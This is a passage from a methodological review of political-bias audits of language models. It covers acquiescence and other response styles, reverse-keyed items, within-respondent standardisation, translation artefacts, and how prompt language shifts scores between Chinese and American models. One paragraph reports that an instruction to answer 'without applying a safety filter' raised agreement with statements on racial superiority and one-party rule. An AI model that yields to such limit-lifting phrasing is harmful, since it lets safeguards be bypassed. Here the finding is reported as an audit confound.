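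Sühr and colleagues reply that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and Chinese and American developers don't share a training set. The results of Didenko and colleagues are some evidence against this, since their models came from various developers. But a stable ranking doesn't show what the instrument measures. A model that is more inclined than other models to agree with any statement will keep its rank across languages and topics, as long as agreement always moves the score in the same direction.

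## Response style: answers that follow the format and not the content

A model that tends to agree with any statement has a response style, a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the question's content. People have response styles too, and psychologists have written about them since at least 1950. Five kinds matter for political audits.

Agreeing with statements regardless of their content is called acquiescence, or yea-saying. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick estimated the effect in people at around 10%, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Some respondents do the opposite and disagree with most statements.

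Extreme answering is a preference for the ends of the scale, and midpoint answering is a preference for its centre. Language models mostly lean toward the centre when they play survey respondents. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) extended their survey of models playing Lithuanian employees to 47 text-generating models. The real employees chose an end of the scale in 27% of their answers and the midpoint in 21%, compared with 3% and 38% for the median model.

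A respondent can also favour an option because of its position or label, such as the first option or the one labelled B. This can look like an attitude even when there is no statement to agree with. If the risky bet in a gambling task is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to prefer risk.

Socially desirable answering means giving the answer that makes a good impression. Unlike the other habits, it depends on what the question says. A respondent who wants to look tolerant accepts the tolerant statement and rejects the intolerant one, just as a tolerant respondent would. In a political audit this may not be an error. If a Chinese developer trains a model to give answers that Chinese regulators find acceptable, those answers are part of the origin imprint. Researchers who want to remove the effect can try rewording the questions. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias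 in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) did this with simulated respondents from three Western European countries, and it helped on only some of the ten questions.

The answer format alone can reverse the order of countries in a comparison. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), two language models simulated participants in the European Social Survey. When the prompt gave only a range of numbers for the answers, the results put some countries in the reverse of their real order. Adding verbal labels to the scale removed these inversions, with the models, simulated people and questions unchanged.

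### Separating the attitude from the habit

Reverse-keyed items make it possible to measure a habit of agreeing and subtract it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe an answer $x$ as

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale and $\theta$ (theta) is the respondent's position on the trait. The key $k$ is +1 for a forward item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reversed item. The bias $b$ is the respondent's tendency to answer toward one end of the scale on every item, positive for yea-saying and negative for nay-saying. The remaining term, $\varepsilon$, is noise.

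Let $F$ be a respondent's average answer to the forward items and $R$ the average answer to the reversed items. With enough items the noise averages out, which leaves

$$F = \theta + b \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

The bias has the same sign in both averages, while the trait has opposite signs. Subtracting one average from the other therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$F - R = 2(\theta - m) \qquad F + R = 2(m + b)$$

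Dividing by two and rearranging gives the two estimates:

$$\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Two invented models answer on a scale from 1 to 5, so the midpoint $m$ is 3. Both answer 4, "agree", to "The state should guide the press", but they differ on the reversed statement, "The press should be free of state guidance".

| | Forward answer | Reversed answer | Trait $\theta$ | Bias $b$ |
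|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

An audit that used only the forward statement would report that both models' answers favor state guidance of the press. With both statements, model A's answers still do, but model B agreed with both, so its answers show only a tendency to agree. A model can also have both a political leaning and a tendency to agree. One that answered 5 and 3 would have the same trait score as A and the same bias as B.

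Many questionnaires have some reversed items but not enough of them. If a share $p$ of the items is reversed, and the researcher flips those answers before averaging, the average score is

$$\theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

The bias disappears only when $p$ is one half. In the invented audit on order and liberty, 5 of the 20 statements were reversed, so $p$ was 0.25 and half of the bias stayed in the score. The 20 points of extra agreement therefore became 10 points of apparent authoritarianism.

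The calculation assumes that respondents understand the reversal. A model that shares A's views but misses the reversal will answer 4 to both items and look exactly like B. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a clear case of this in Microsoft-Decision-1, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of text. On "I usually resist new ideas" it averaged 3.86, while the employees averaged 1.86. Its answers to forward items were slightly lower than theirs, so a general habit of agreeing cannot explain the result. An auditor should therefore look at the averages for forward and reversed items separately before calling their half-sum acquiescence.

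### Fifty-six models on personality and risk

Meyer and colleagues applied their equation to 56 models, counting each model as one respondent. Ten were proprietary, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, and 46 were open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. The researchers used 29 instruments, of which five were the scales of a 300-item Big Five personality questionnaire and 24 measured willingness to take risks, through self-descriptions and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. For comparison, they had personality answers from 20,993 people and risk answers from 1,507.

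The main test is the correlation between $F$ and $R$ across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high $F$ have a low $R$, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, the two averages rise together and the correlation is positive. On the five personality traits, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people and between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number to every item only reduced the models' range to between +0.55 and +0.74.

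The correlation also shows how much of the variation is bias. When the trait and the bias are independent and noise is negligible, $F$ and $R$ each have the variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and their covariance is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation $\rho$ (rho), and from it follows the share of variation between respondents that is due to bias:

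$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, $\rho$ was +0.68 in the models and −0.82 in people, so bias accounts for 84% of the variation between models and 9% of the variation between people. Across the five traits, bias's share ranges from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people.

Bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, not of any single answer. This share also depends on how much the models differ in the trait being measured. If every developer trained its assistant to be equally friendly, almost all the remaining variation in friendliness scores would come from bias, even if the bias were tiny.

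Across the instruments that allow the comparison, the bias had an average absolute size of 0.48 in open-weight models and 0.23 in proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 in the average person. More capable models therefore do better, though none of the 56 had a bias as small as the average person's. Model size alone helps little. Among the open-weight models, its correlation with bias was only −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait, and was not statistically significant for any trait.

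Yea-saying cannot explain the pattern either. A tendency to please users would push all models toward the same end of the scale, but some lean toward the high end and others toward the low end. The bias can therefore hide a real gap between countries as easily as it can create a false one.

The result also explains why Cronbach's alpha can look so good for language models. The models used the scale consistently, which raises alpha when few items are reversed and lowers it when half are. Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reversed items, but fell to around zero or below on balanced instruments, reaching −0.52 on one task. Across all 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the average agreement between items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

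Meyer and colleagues found that the pattern held under ten combinations of prompt settings, including one that flipped the order of the answer options for all items. It also held when they used only reversed items without a negation. This changed the correlations by at most 0.08, so trouble with the word "not" is not the main cause.

### From personality to politics

None of the 29 instruments is political, and the study did not compare developer countries, so it does not show that 81–90% of the difference between Chinese and American models on a political questionnaire is an artefact. The average bias differed even between the two areas the study covers, at 0.30 for personality and 0.51 for risk.

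Response bias may account for a smaller share of the measured differences between models on some political questions than on personality questions, because the real differences may be larger. Developers everywhere want a helpful and even-tempered assistant, so their models may hardly differ in personality. But Chinese law gives developers a reason to train in a particular position on Taiwan or Xinjiang.

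The warning about design does carry over to political questionnaires. The same models can answer political statements in the same way, producing a stable, consistent-looking profile that mostly reflects how they use the scale. A questionnaire with few reversed items cannot detect this problem, so a high alpha or stable results over repeated runs cannot rule it out.

### US–China tensions, asked in both directions

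*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that pairs every claim with its exact opposite. One item states that an official American promise to defend Taiwan would help stability in the Taiwan Strait more than harm it. The reversed item states that the promise would do more harm than good, so agreeing with both is inconsistent.

The audit has one such pair on each of seven topics: Taiwan, tariffs, the South China Sea, Xinjiang, the Belt and Road Initiative (China's overseas infrastructure programme), chip restrictions, and China's alternatives to the dollar. Five Chinese models, five American models and the French Mistral Small answered in English and in Mandarin. The audit gave each model each version 64 times in each language, adding a randomly chosen introduction and ending to the prompt each time, and collected 19,712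 answers. The options ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" without a midpoint.

The researchers converted every answer to a scale from −2 (most pro-Chinese) to +2 (most pro-American). A model's net bias is its average score across the claims and their opposites. A model that agrees equally with a claim and its opposite has a net bias of zero, so despite its name, net bias corresponds to the trait in Meyer and colleagues' equation and not to $b$. The raw agreement in the last column is the average answer before conversion, with agreement counted as positive, and corresponds to $b$.

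| Model | Developer country | Net bias | Swing | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | −1.19 | 0.24 | +0.28 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | −0.74 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | China | −0.73 | 0.22 | −0.54 |
| ByteDance Seed 2.0 Lite | China | −0.72 | 0.01 | +0.13 |
| GLM 5.1 | China | −0.35 | 0.30 | −0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | US | −0.28 | 0.27 | −0.69 |
| Grok 4.3 | US | −0.07 | 0.01 | +0.02 |
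| GPT-5.3 | US | +0.03 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Mistral Small | France | +0.05 | 0.22 | +1.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | +0.41 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | US | +0.52 | 0.08 | +0.89 |

The Chinese models average −0.75 and the American models +0.12, where negative scores favor China. Every Chinese model scores below zero, and even the highest, GLM, scores below every American model. The American models fall on both sides of zero. After a correction for testing eleven models at once, only four differ reliably from neutral, all of them Chinese. The gap between the two groups ranges from 0.14 on alternatives to the dollar, where both groups' answers favor China, to 1.50 on Taiwan.

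Mistral shows why the reversed claims were necessary. It agrees with almost everything, so with the affirmative claims alone it would have looked pro-American on Taiwan and pro-Chinese on the Belt and Road Initiative. With the affirmative and reversed claims taken together, it is almost exactly neutral.

The swing column is a less reliable measure of acquiescence than Guey and colleagues take it to be. Swing is half the difference between a model's average in the affirmative direction and its average in the reversed direction. Guey and colleagues calculate it after scoring each answer by the country it favors and averaging over topics. Agreement with the affirmative claim is pro-American on four topics and pro-Chinese on three, so when a model agrees with everything, three topics cancel three others and only a seventh of the agreement remains in the swing. GPT-4o mini, for example, has the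 second-highest raw agreement but a swing of 0.08.

This undermines the paper's main comparison, between Mistral and Qwen. The paper says the two models have the same habit of agreeing, because both have a swing of 0.22, and concludes that only Qwen has a real position. But their raw agreement shows opposite habits, since Mistral agrees most of the time and Qwen disagrees more often than it agrees. The conclusion about their positions still holds, because it is based on net bias, which cancels out the agreement within each topic and does not depend on the swing.

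### Mandarin, Portuguese and the strength of an answer

When Guey and colleagues switched their prompts from English to Mandarin, the answers of all eleven models shifted toward China, by an average of 0.84 points. A tendency to agree more in Mandarin cannot explain this shift, since it would raise agreement with the claims and their opposites equally.

The researchers repeated the audit in Portuguese, which has no obvious connection to the dispute, to test whether any foreign language would have the same effect. The average shift was 0.12 points toward China, a seventh of the shift in Mandarin, and only eight of the eleven models shifted in that direction. Most of the effect is therefore specific to Mandarin, though a small part may come from switching out of English.

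Changing the language of the questions shifts the scores by about as much as the 0.87-point gap between the two groups of models. In the published scores, Chinese models questioned in English and American models questioned in Mandarin score almost the same, about −0.2. An audit that questioned each group in its home language would report a gap of about 1.7 points, twice the gap in a common language.

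Part of the Mandarin effect looks like extreme answering, which reversing the claims does not remove. On the dollar question, Qwen went from −1.00 in English to −1.96 in Mandarin. It took China's side in both languages, but its typical answer moved from the ordinary option to the "strongly" option. Grok became more strongly pro-American in Mandarin on two questions, going from +1.01 to +1.70 on Taiwan and from +0.97 to +1.76 on chip restrictions. Other changes are real reversals, such as Grok's move from +1.12 to −1.63 on the Belt and Road Initiative. The equation with $\theta$ and $b$ has no term for extreme answering, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. A simple remedy is to report how often a model takes each side alongside its average score.

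Another limit is that the audit uses only one pair of claims per topic, so odd wording can affect a whole topic. Most importantly, it includes only one model from each developer, except for two from OpenAI, so it cannot separate the effect of country from that of company. Still, the audit shows that acquiescence is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups, which few political audits can do.

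### Wording and answer order on the Political Compass

To detect a preference for the first option or for the letter A, a researcher has to change the format and keep the statement, because reversing the statement's content does not reveal such a preference. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. The study used four sizes of Gemma 3, an open-weight family from Google, and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3. For each model, it sampled 300 combinations of language (14 in all), introductory text, instruction, order of question and options, and style of answer label.

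The test's owners do not publish its scoring rule, so the researchers submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and worked it out from the results. Eighteen statements count toward the economic axis and 43 toward the social axis. Both axes run from −10 to +10. On the economic axis, agreement counts as left-wing on nine statements and right-wing on the other nine. On the social axis, agreement moves the score one way on 12 statements and the other way on 31.

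This imbalance has a large effect. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which counts as clearly authoritarian on the test. The formula for unbalanced questionnaires predicts almost the same social score. With 12 of 43 items on the smaller side, $1 - 2p$ is 0.44, so 44% of the maximum bias of 10 points, or 4.4 points, stays in the score.

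Debevc and colleagues dealt with position and label preferences by presenting the options in four ways: in the original order, with the order of the answers reversed, with the labels reversed, and with both reversed. A model that follows only positions or labels then averages zero on both axes. This doesn't correct for a model that always chooses "agree", because it picks the same answer in all four versions and the imbalance between the statements still affects its score.

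On a balanced questionnaire, a model that ignores the statements looks like a centrist. The share of its individual answers that point in the libertarian-left direction helps distinguish it from a moderate model, since chance would give 50%. The smallest Gemma model was at 50% on both axes, so its central position comes from not responding to the content. The largest Gemma reached 71% on the economic axis and 70% on the social axis, and the largest Qwen reached 67% and 69%. On this test, the American family (Gemma) and the Chinese family (Qwen) lean in the same direction by about the same amount, but two families are too few to support a conclusion about countries.

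The larger models' scores still depended on how the questions were asked. Changing the language often shifted them by 0.5 to 0.8 points. That would not move a model such as the 12-billion-weight Gemma, which scored −2.73 on the economic axis, across the centre, but it could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Letting a model write before it chose an option had a larger effect. On 12 matched English prompts per model, models scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian when they reasoned at length first than when they chose directly, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain with so few prompts.

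One sentence in the prompt could also produce acquiescence. Some versions told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In conversations without a persona, this raised agreement by 1.22 steps on a four-step scale for a statement that a one-party state has an efficiency advantage, by 1.32 for one about racial superiority, and by 1.20 for one about astrology. These examples were picked afterwards from among the largest changes, but an auditor who saw only the one-party question could have mistaken the change for a political shift.

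### Standardising within each respondent

When a questionnaire has already been used and nobody can add reversed items, researchers often try to remove response style afterwards. The common method is to standardise the answers within each respondent:

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the respondent's average answer over all items and $s$ is the standard deviation of that respondent's answers. Subtracting the average removes a general lean toward one end of the scale, and dividing by $s$ removes differences in how widely respondents spread their answers.

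*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) used the method as a check in a study with human listeners, who each gave 36 ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers measured acquiescence as a participant's average rating and extreme answering as the share of ratings at 1 or 5, then standardised the ratings. Standardising removes differences in the groups' average ratings and leaves only which items each group rates above or below its own average.

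How much of an attitude survives depends on the balance of the questionnaire. In the equation with $\theta$ and $b$, a respondent's average answer is

$$\bar{x} = m + b + (1 - 2p)(\theta - m)$$

If half of the items are reversed, the last term is zero, and subtracting $\bar{x}$ removes the bias and leaves the attitude intact. If no items are reversed, the average contains the whole attitude, and subtracting it removes the attitude along with the bias. Suppose all 20 statements favour order. One model answers 4 to half of them and 5 to the other half, and another answers 1 and 2 to the same halves. After standardisation their scores are identical, although the first model agrees with every statement and the second disagrees with every one.

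Dividing by $s$ can remove real differences even on a balanced questionnaire. A model that answers 4 to "The state should guide the press" and 2 to its opposite expresses a more moderate position than one that answers 5 and 1, but standardisation turns both pairs into +1 and −1. This correction is right if the second model merely prefers the ends of the scale, but it removes a real difference if that model holds a stronger view. We cannot tell which is true from the answers alone.

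A model that gives the same answer every time has an $s$ of zero, so it has no standardised score. The music study left out one participant for this reason, and five of the 56 models in the study by Meyer and colleagues would have been excluded too.

Standardisation also does not remove the effects of misreading reversed items or giving socially desirable answers, because both change the pattern across items. It suits questions about patterns, such as whether Chinese models side with their government more on Taiwan than on trade, compared with American models. The half-difference between forward and reversed items is better for measuring which group is more authoritarian overall, because it removes the habit of agreeing and keeps the size of the attitude.

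## Translation: whether the question stays the same

An audit that gives a model a questionnaire in English and then in Spanish changes both the language and the wording. If the score shifts, the model may answer political questions differently in Spanish, or the Spanish statements may mean something slightly different from the English ones. In the second case, even a model that treats both languages alike would get different scores.

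Political vocabulary makes it hard to keep a question the same in translation. In the United States a "liberal" is someone on the left, while a French *libéral* usually wants free markets and a smaller state. Translating "Liberals have too much influence" word for word into French therefore changes whom the statement criticises. The usual Chinese word for "propaganda", 宣传 (*xuanchuan*), also covers publicity and public information campaigns and is much less negative than the English word. The Chinese word for "individualism", 个人主义 (*geren zhuyi*), sounds worse than the English one because it often suggests selfishness.

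Reverse-keyed items cancel out a habit of agreeing, but they don't correct for a translation that changes a word's connotations. If the translated word for "order" sounds more favourable than the original, agreement rises with statements in favour of order and falls with statements against it, just as it would if the model really leaned toward order.

Let $Y(\ell, v)$ be a model's score in language $\ell$ on version $v$ of the questionnaire. An audit with one version per language observes

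$$Y(\text{Spanish}, v_1) - Y(\text{English}, v_0)$$

where both the language and the version differ. Nobody can ask the English wording in Spanish, so the effect of language never appears entirely alone. But a researcher can obtain a second Spanish version and calculate

$$Y(\text{Spanish}, v_1) - Y(\text{Spanish}, v_2)$$

Here the language is the same, so apart from random variation the difference comes from the wording. If this difference is much smaller than the first, the choice of translation probably did not cause the shift.

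### How cross-national surveys translate

Survey organisations put a lot of work into keeping a question's meaning the same in translation. In the European Social Survey's procedure, two translators work independently from the English source. They go through both drafts with a reviewer who knows questionnaire design, and an adjudicator settles anything unresolved. Where the drafts differ, the source is often ambiguous, which a single translator might never notice. Interviewers then test the translation on a small group before the real survey, and the team documents its decisions.

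Back-translation is an older check. Someone who has not seen the original translates the new version back, and the researcher compares the two texts. This catches omissions and lost negations but often misses loaded words. For example, "liberal" becomes *libéral* in French and comes back as "liberal", so the comparison doesn't show that the two words differ in political meaning. Pretesting is more likely to reveal such differences, because interviewers can ask people to explain a statement in their own words.

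### What model audits do

Few audits of language models go this far. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how well models match public opinion in Asia, comes fairly close. The researchers used human translators, about 70% of them native speakers, and gave some questions to several of them. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The researchers also back-translated some of the questions by machine. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three bilingual reviewers per language rated 100 translated questions. One criterion was whether people would respond to the translation as they would to the English, which is closer to what an audit should check than accuracy alone.

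Many others use machine translation with lighter checks. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) used Google Translate to put its prompts into Russian, French and Chinese, and checked them for fluency and consistent meaning. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) translated policy statements into English with the commercial program DeepL and checked a subset by hand. *RealityTest* (2026), which surveyed people in several languages about how they probe an AI's identity, back-translated everything and had a French-speaking author read the French. It still warns that the Chinese and Hindi responses may partly reflect translation artefacts.

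Machine translation can reverse a statement's meaning. *XNLIeu* (2024) reports that it turned "No, I live off campus" into "I don't live off campus" in a Basque test set that professional translators later corrected. An error like that on a political questionnaire would flip the item's score. Newer systems probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining errors may not be politically neutral. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, name both problems as confounds in multilingual audits. Their earlier study, *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025), compared language models' translations of European Parliament speeches across 420 language pairs. The models translated the traditional left and right better than the radical left, the far right and the Greens. A statement in the style of a nationalist manifesto may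 therefore be translated less well than a social-democratic one.

Translations by language models can also err in the opposite direction and hide a real difference. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. On Belebele, a reading test, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% on the model's translation and 94.1% on the human one. On XNLI, a test of logical inference, the figures were 91.2%, 87.1% and 81.2%. The researchers think this is probably because model translations stay close to the English source. These tests are not political and have right answers, but a political audit translated this way might also understate how differently a model responds to text that a native speaker would write.

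### One questionnaire in several translations

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) directly tested whether translation explains the shifts. They gave all 62 statements of the Political Compass to three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), the Chinese Qwen-2.5 and the French Mistral Large. Each model answered the official English, Spanish and French versions four times. They put each statement in a separate conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Of 3,720 planned answers, 3,711 were usable.

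All five models scored left of centre on economics in every language, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language were on the libertarian side of the social axis. The scores still varied a good deal between languages. From English to French, GPT-3.5 moved 4.78 points to the right on the economic axis and 4.18 points in the authoritarian direction on the social axis. GPT-4o and Mistral Large each moved more than two points in the libertarian direction, while Qwen hardly moved on either axis.

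Levy Yeyati and colleagues resampled the statements 10,000 times to see whether a few statements produced a given shift. Five models, two axes and three pairs of languages gave 30 shifts. Of these, 13 were robust, meaning that at least the middle 90% of the resamples fell on the same side of zero. The shifts that passed at the 95% level were more than twice as large as their standard deviation between runs.

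Of the ten pairs the five models form, four changed order on each axis between English and Spanish. Between English and French, four changed order on the economic axis and five on the social axis. These counts make the change look larger than it is. The three OpenAI models are within 0.07 points of one another on the economic axis in English, so their order there means little. All four economic reversals in Spanish involve Mistral Large, which moves from the least left-wing of the five models to the most.

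The reversals still matter for comparisons between countries. Qwen has the most left-wing economic score of the five models in English but the second least left-wing in French, mostly because three other models move left past it. Qwen is 0.56 points to the left of GPT-5.2 in English and 1.47 points to its right in French. Qwen's English score varied by about 0.7 points between runs (one standard deviation), so the English gap could easily be chance, but the French gap is large compared with the noise. An audit run only in English would have missed this difference between the Chinese and the American model, or reported it backwards.

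For the retest, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used DeepL to make new Spanish and French translations of the English questionnaire. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version. The researchers also made paraphrases in all three languages by translating each questionnaire into German and back. The table shows two of the comparisons. Positive numbers mean further right on the economic axis and more authoritarian on the social axis than in English.

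| Model | Spanish, economic: official | DeepL | Paraphrase | French, social: official | DeepL | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 | +4.18 | +3.49 | +3.82 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 | −2.41 | −2.00 | −2.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 | −0.83 | −0.99 | −0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 | −0.63 | −1.00 | −0.31 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 | −2.04 | −2.27 | −1.67 |

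The new translations largely reproduced the original pattern. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their sign and stayed robust. The exception was Mistral's economic shift in Spanish, which shrank. Averaged over models, axes and the two languages, switching from the official translation to DeepL's moved a score by 0.42 points. That is about a third of the 1.37-point change from English to the official translation, which combines the effects of language and translation. But six other shifts became robust, and Qwen's economic score in Spanish went from 0.31 points left of its French score to 1.06 points right of it.

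A check of the Spanish items supports the same conclusion. Before looking at any answers, the researchers reviewed all 62 statements and flagged ten whose meaning had changed in the official Spanish version. These ten account for 17% of the total movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, not much more than one would expect from ten typical statements. Leaving them out did not change the sign of any robust shift between English and Spanish.

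The paraphrases changed the results more. GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish disappeared, and the other four models now all had a robust shift to the left, which only Mistral had shown before. Much of this apparent move to the left in Spanish is probably a move to the right in the English baseline, because rewording the English alone moved four models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on economics. Two passes of machine translation may also have altered what some statements mean, so part of the change could come from content rather than style. The French social shifts were much steadier. They kept their direction for all five models in all three versions, though the smaller ones were not robust every time.

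Scores on a second test, the Political Coordinates Test from the quiz website IDRlabs, also differed by language, but the pattern of shifts was not the same. In Spanish, GPT-5.2, Qwen and Mistral moved robustly to the left on economics, while GPT-3.5 did not move to the right as it had on the first test. Only Mistral moved left on both tests with the official questionnaires. A claim that a particular model is more right-wing in Spanish would therefore need support from more than one questionnaire.

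### Why other audits disagree

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, also found a strong effect of language. They tested 15 models in the 33 official languages of the 50 most populous countries, and sometimes told the model to take on a nationality. Changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as far as changing the nationality did. But the questionnaires were machine-translated, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out, so an unknown part of the spread comes from the translation.

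Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by giving seven open models the official Political Compass in 14 languages. They also varied the instruction around each statement in 11 ways. This guards against one instruction's wording skewing the answers, but it cannot reveal a badly translated statement, because the statement never changes. Of the 91 language pairs, the number with a significant difference on the social axis ranged from 16 for the small Qwen-3-8B to 53 for Aya-Expanse-32B, from the Canadian company Cohere.

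These counts do not measure how large the differences are, because small differences are easier to detect when a model answers more consistently. The smaller Aya model had only 28 significant pairs, although its scores spread over several quadrants of the compass. The larger model had 53, even with the scores for nearly all languages in a tight cluster.

Studies also differ on the direction of the effect. Gurgurov and colleagues found that models gave some of their most left-libertarian answers in English. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), which reuses the 50-country benchmark of Helwe and colleagues with other models, found that answers in English were slightly more conservative on economics than those in other European languages.

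Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice applications, websites that match voters with parties, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They tested whether 15 models answered consistently when statements were paraphrased, negated or reversed and when the answer options were reordered, and kept the six that passed at least half of the tests. Overall, the models' answers in the other four languages did not differ significantly from their answers in English. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which got more support in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. They then trained two of the models to favour left-wing or right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos, and the answers moved by almost the same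 amount in all five languages.

Language distance explains part of the disagreement. Gurgurov and colleagues found the most unusual patterns in Turkish, Persian, Slovenian and Polish, none of which Weeber and colleagues tested. But language distance cannot explain the conflict with Levy Yeyati and colleagues, whose three languages are all among Weeber's five. A distant language also does not always produce a shift, since *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* reports only marginal differences in Russian and Chinese.

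Model selection probably matters too, because a screen that removes models whose answers change with the wording is likely to remove some whose answers change with the language. But GPT-3.5 passed the screen, and its answers moved furthest in the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues. The two studies may have tested different versions of it, but the choice of questionnaire probably still explains much of the difference in their results. Weeber and colleagues averaged each of their 239 statements over 72 combinations of statement wording and prompt, so no single combination had much effect. The Political Compass has 62 statements, normally in a single wording.

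The two studies also report different quantities. Weeber and colleagues mainly looked for a language effect that the models share, though they also found significant differences within some individual models. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a shared effect. In the French social column of the table, the average shift is −0.35 points, but the average size of a shift, ignoring direction, is 2.02. So there may be no general French effect even though individual models change a lot in French. These individual changes matter for a comparison between Chinese and American models, because a shift that all models share doesn't change the gap between them.

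### Telling a translation artefact from a language effect

A second independent translation is the most useful single check, but it cannot reveal a fault that both versions share. DeepL and a human translator may both choose *libéral*, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the translation is accurate. Bilingual readers can catch such words if they mark changes of meaning and tone before seeing any answers. An auditor can also translate in the other direction, starting with statements that Chinese researchers wrote in Chinese. If a shift appears only when the Chinese text is the translation, the translation is the more likely cause. Weeber and colleagues found that answers to original and translated statements differed significantly, though the originals in different languages may also concern different countries' politics.

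Paraphrases in the source language show how far wording alone can move a score. A shift between languages that is no larger than this is weak evidence of a language effect. Adding another language is a poor substitute for such checks. In the April version of *Same Model, Different Politics?* (2026), Levy Yeyati and colleagues argued that shifts in French as well as Spanish suggested that translation was not the cause. But the French questionnaire is also a translation, with its own faults, and the DeepL retest in the later version is much better evidence.

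Comparing models on the same text can also help detect translation errors, since a mistranslated statement should push most competent models in the same direction. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used the Swiss government's own German, French, Italian and Romansh texts on 48 referendums, so he did not have to translate them. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages on 98% of the referendums, Qwen 3.5 Plus on 83%, DeepSeek V3.2 on 81% and Mistral Large on 50%. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 94% of the proposals in Italian and on 54% to 65% in the other languages. No other model had a comparable jump in Italian, so a fault in the Italian texts is unlikely to explain the difference.

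The consistent models are weaker evidence that the texts are equivalent. GPT-5.4's votes matched the real outcome 98% of the time, so it may have remembered results from its training data. However, Barmettler found no significant drop in matches for votes held after the models' release.

This comparison doesn't help when all the models shift in the same direction. In the audit of US–China tensions, all eleven models shifted toward China's side when asked in Mandarin. Either a slanted translation or a real language effect would produce that result. To tell which caused the shift, an auditor would need a second Mandarin version by independent translators, and bilingual readers to check both versions for words that favour one side.

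## Prompt language: the same model answering differently in Chinese and English

If independent translators and bilingual readers agree that a Chinese question means the same as its English original, and a model still sides with Beijing more often in Chinese, the translation is unlikely to be the cause. The model's weights are the same in both conversations, so something about the language must change the answer. This could happen in at least four ways, and whether the shift has anything to do with the developer's country depends on which of them are responsible.

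### Four explanations

The model may have learned each language from different source texts. Much of the Chinese text on the internet has passed through censorship, and models' training data includes text from Chinese state media. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a prompt in a given language makes a model rely more on the evidence and framings common in that language. If so, answers should differ greatly between languages on topics that Chinese and foreign media cover differently, such as Xinjiang, and only slightly on other topics. American models should show the same pattern, because they learned Chinese from much the same internet text. Base models should show it too, since the cause would precede post-training.

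The model may instead be responding to the user's likely location. Someone who writes in simplified Chinese characters probably lives in mainland China, and a model trained to give answers that users like may give one that suits a reader there. If so, an English prompt that mentions an office in Shanghai should have a similar effect, and the gap between the languages should disappear once both prompts name the same place.

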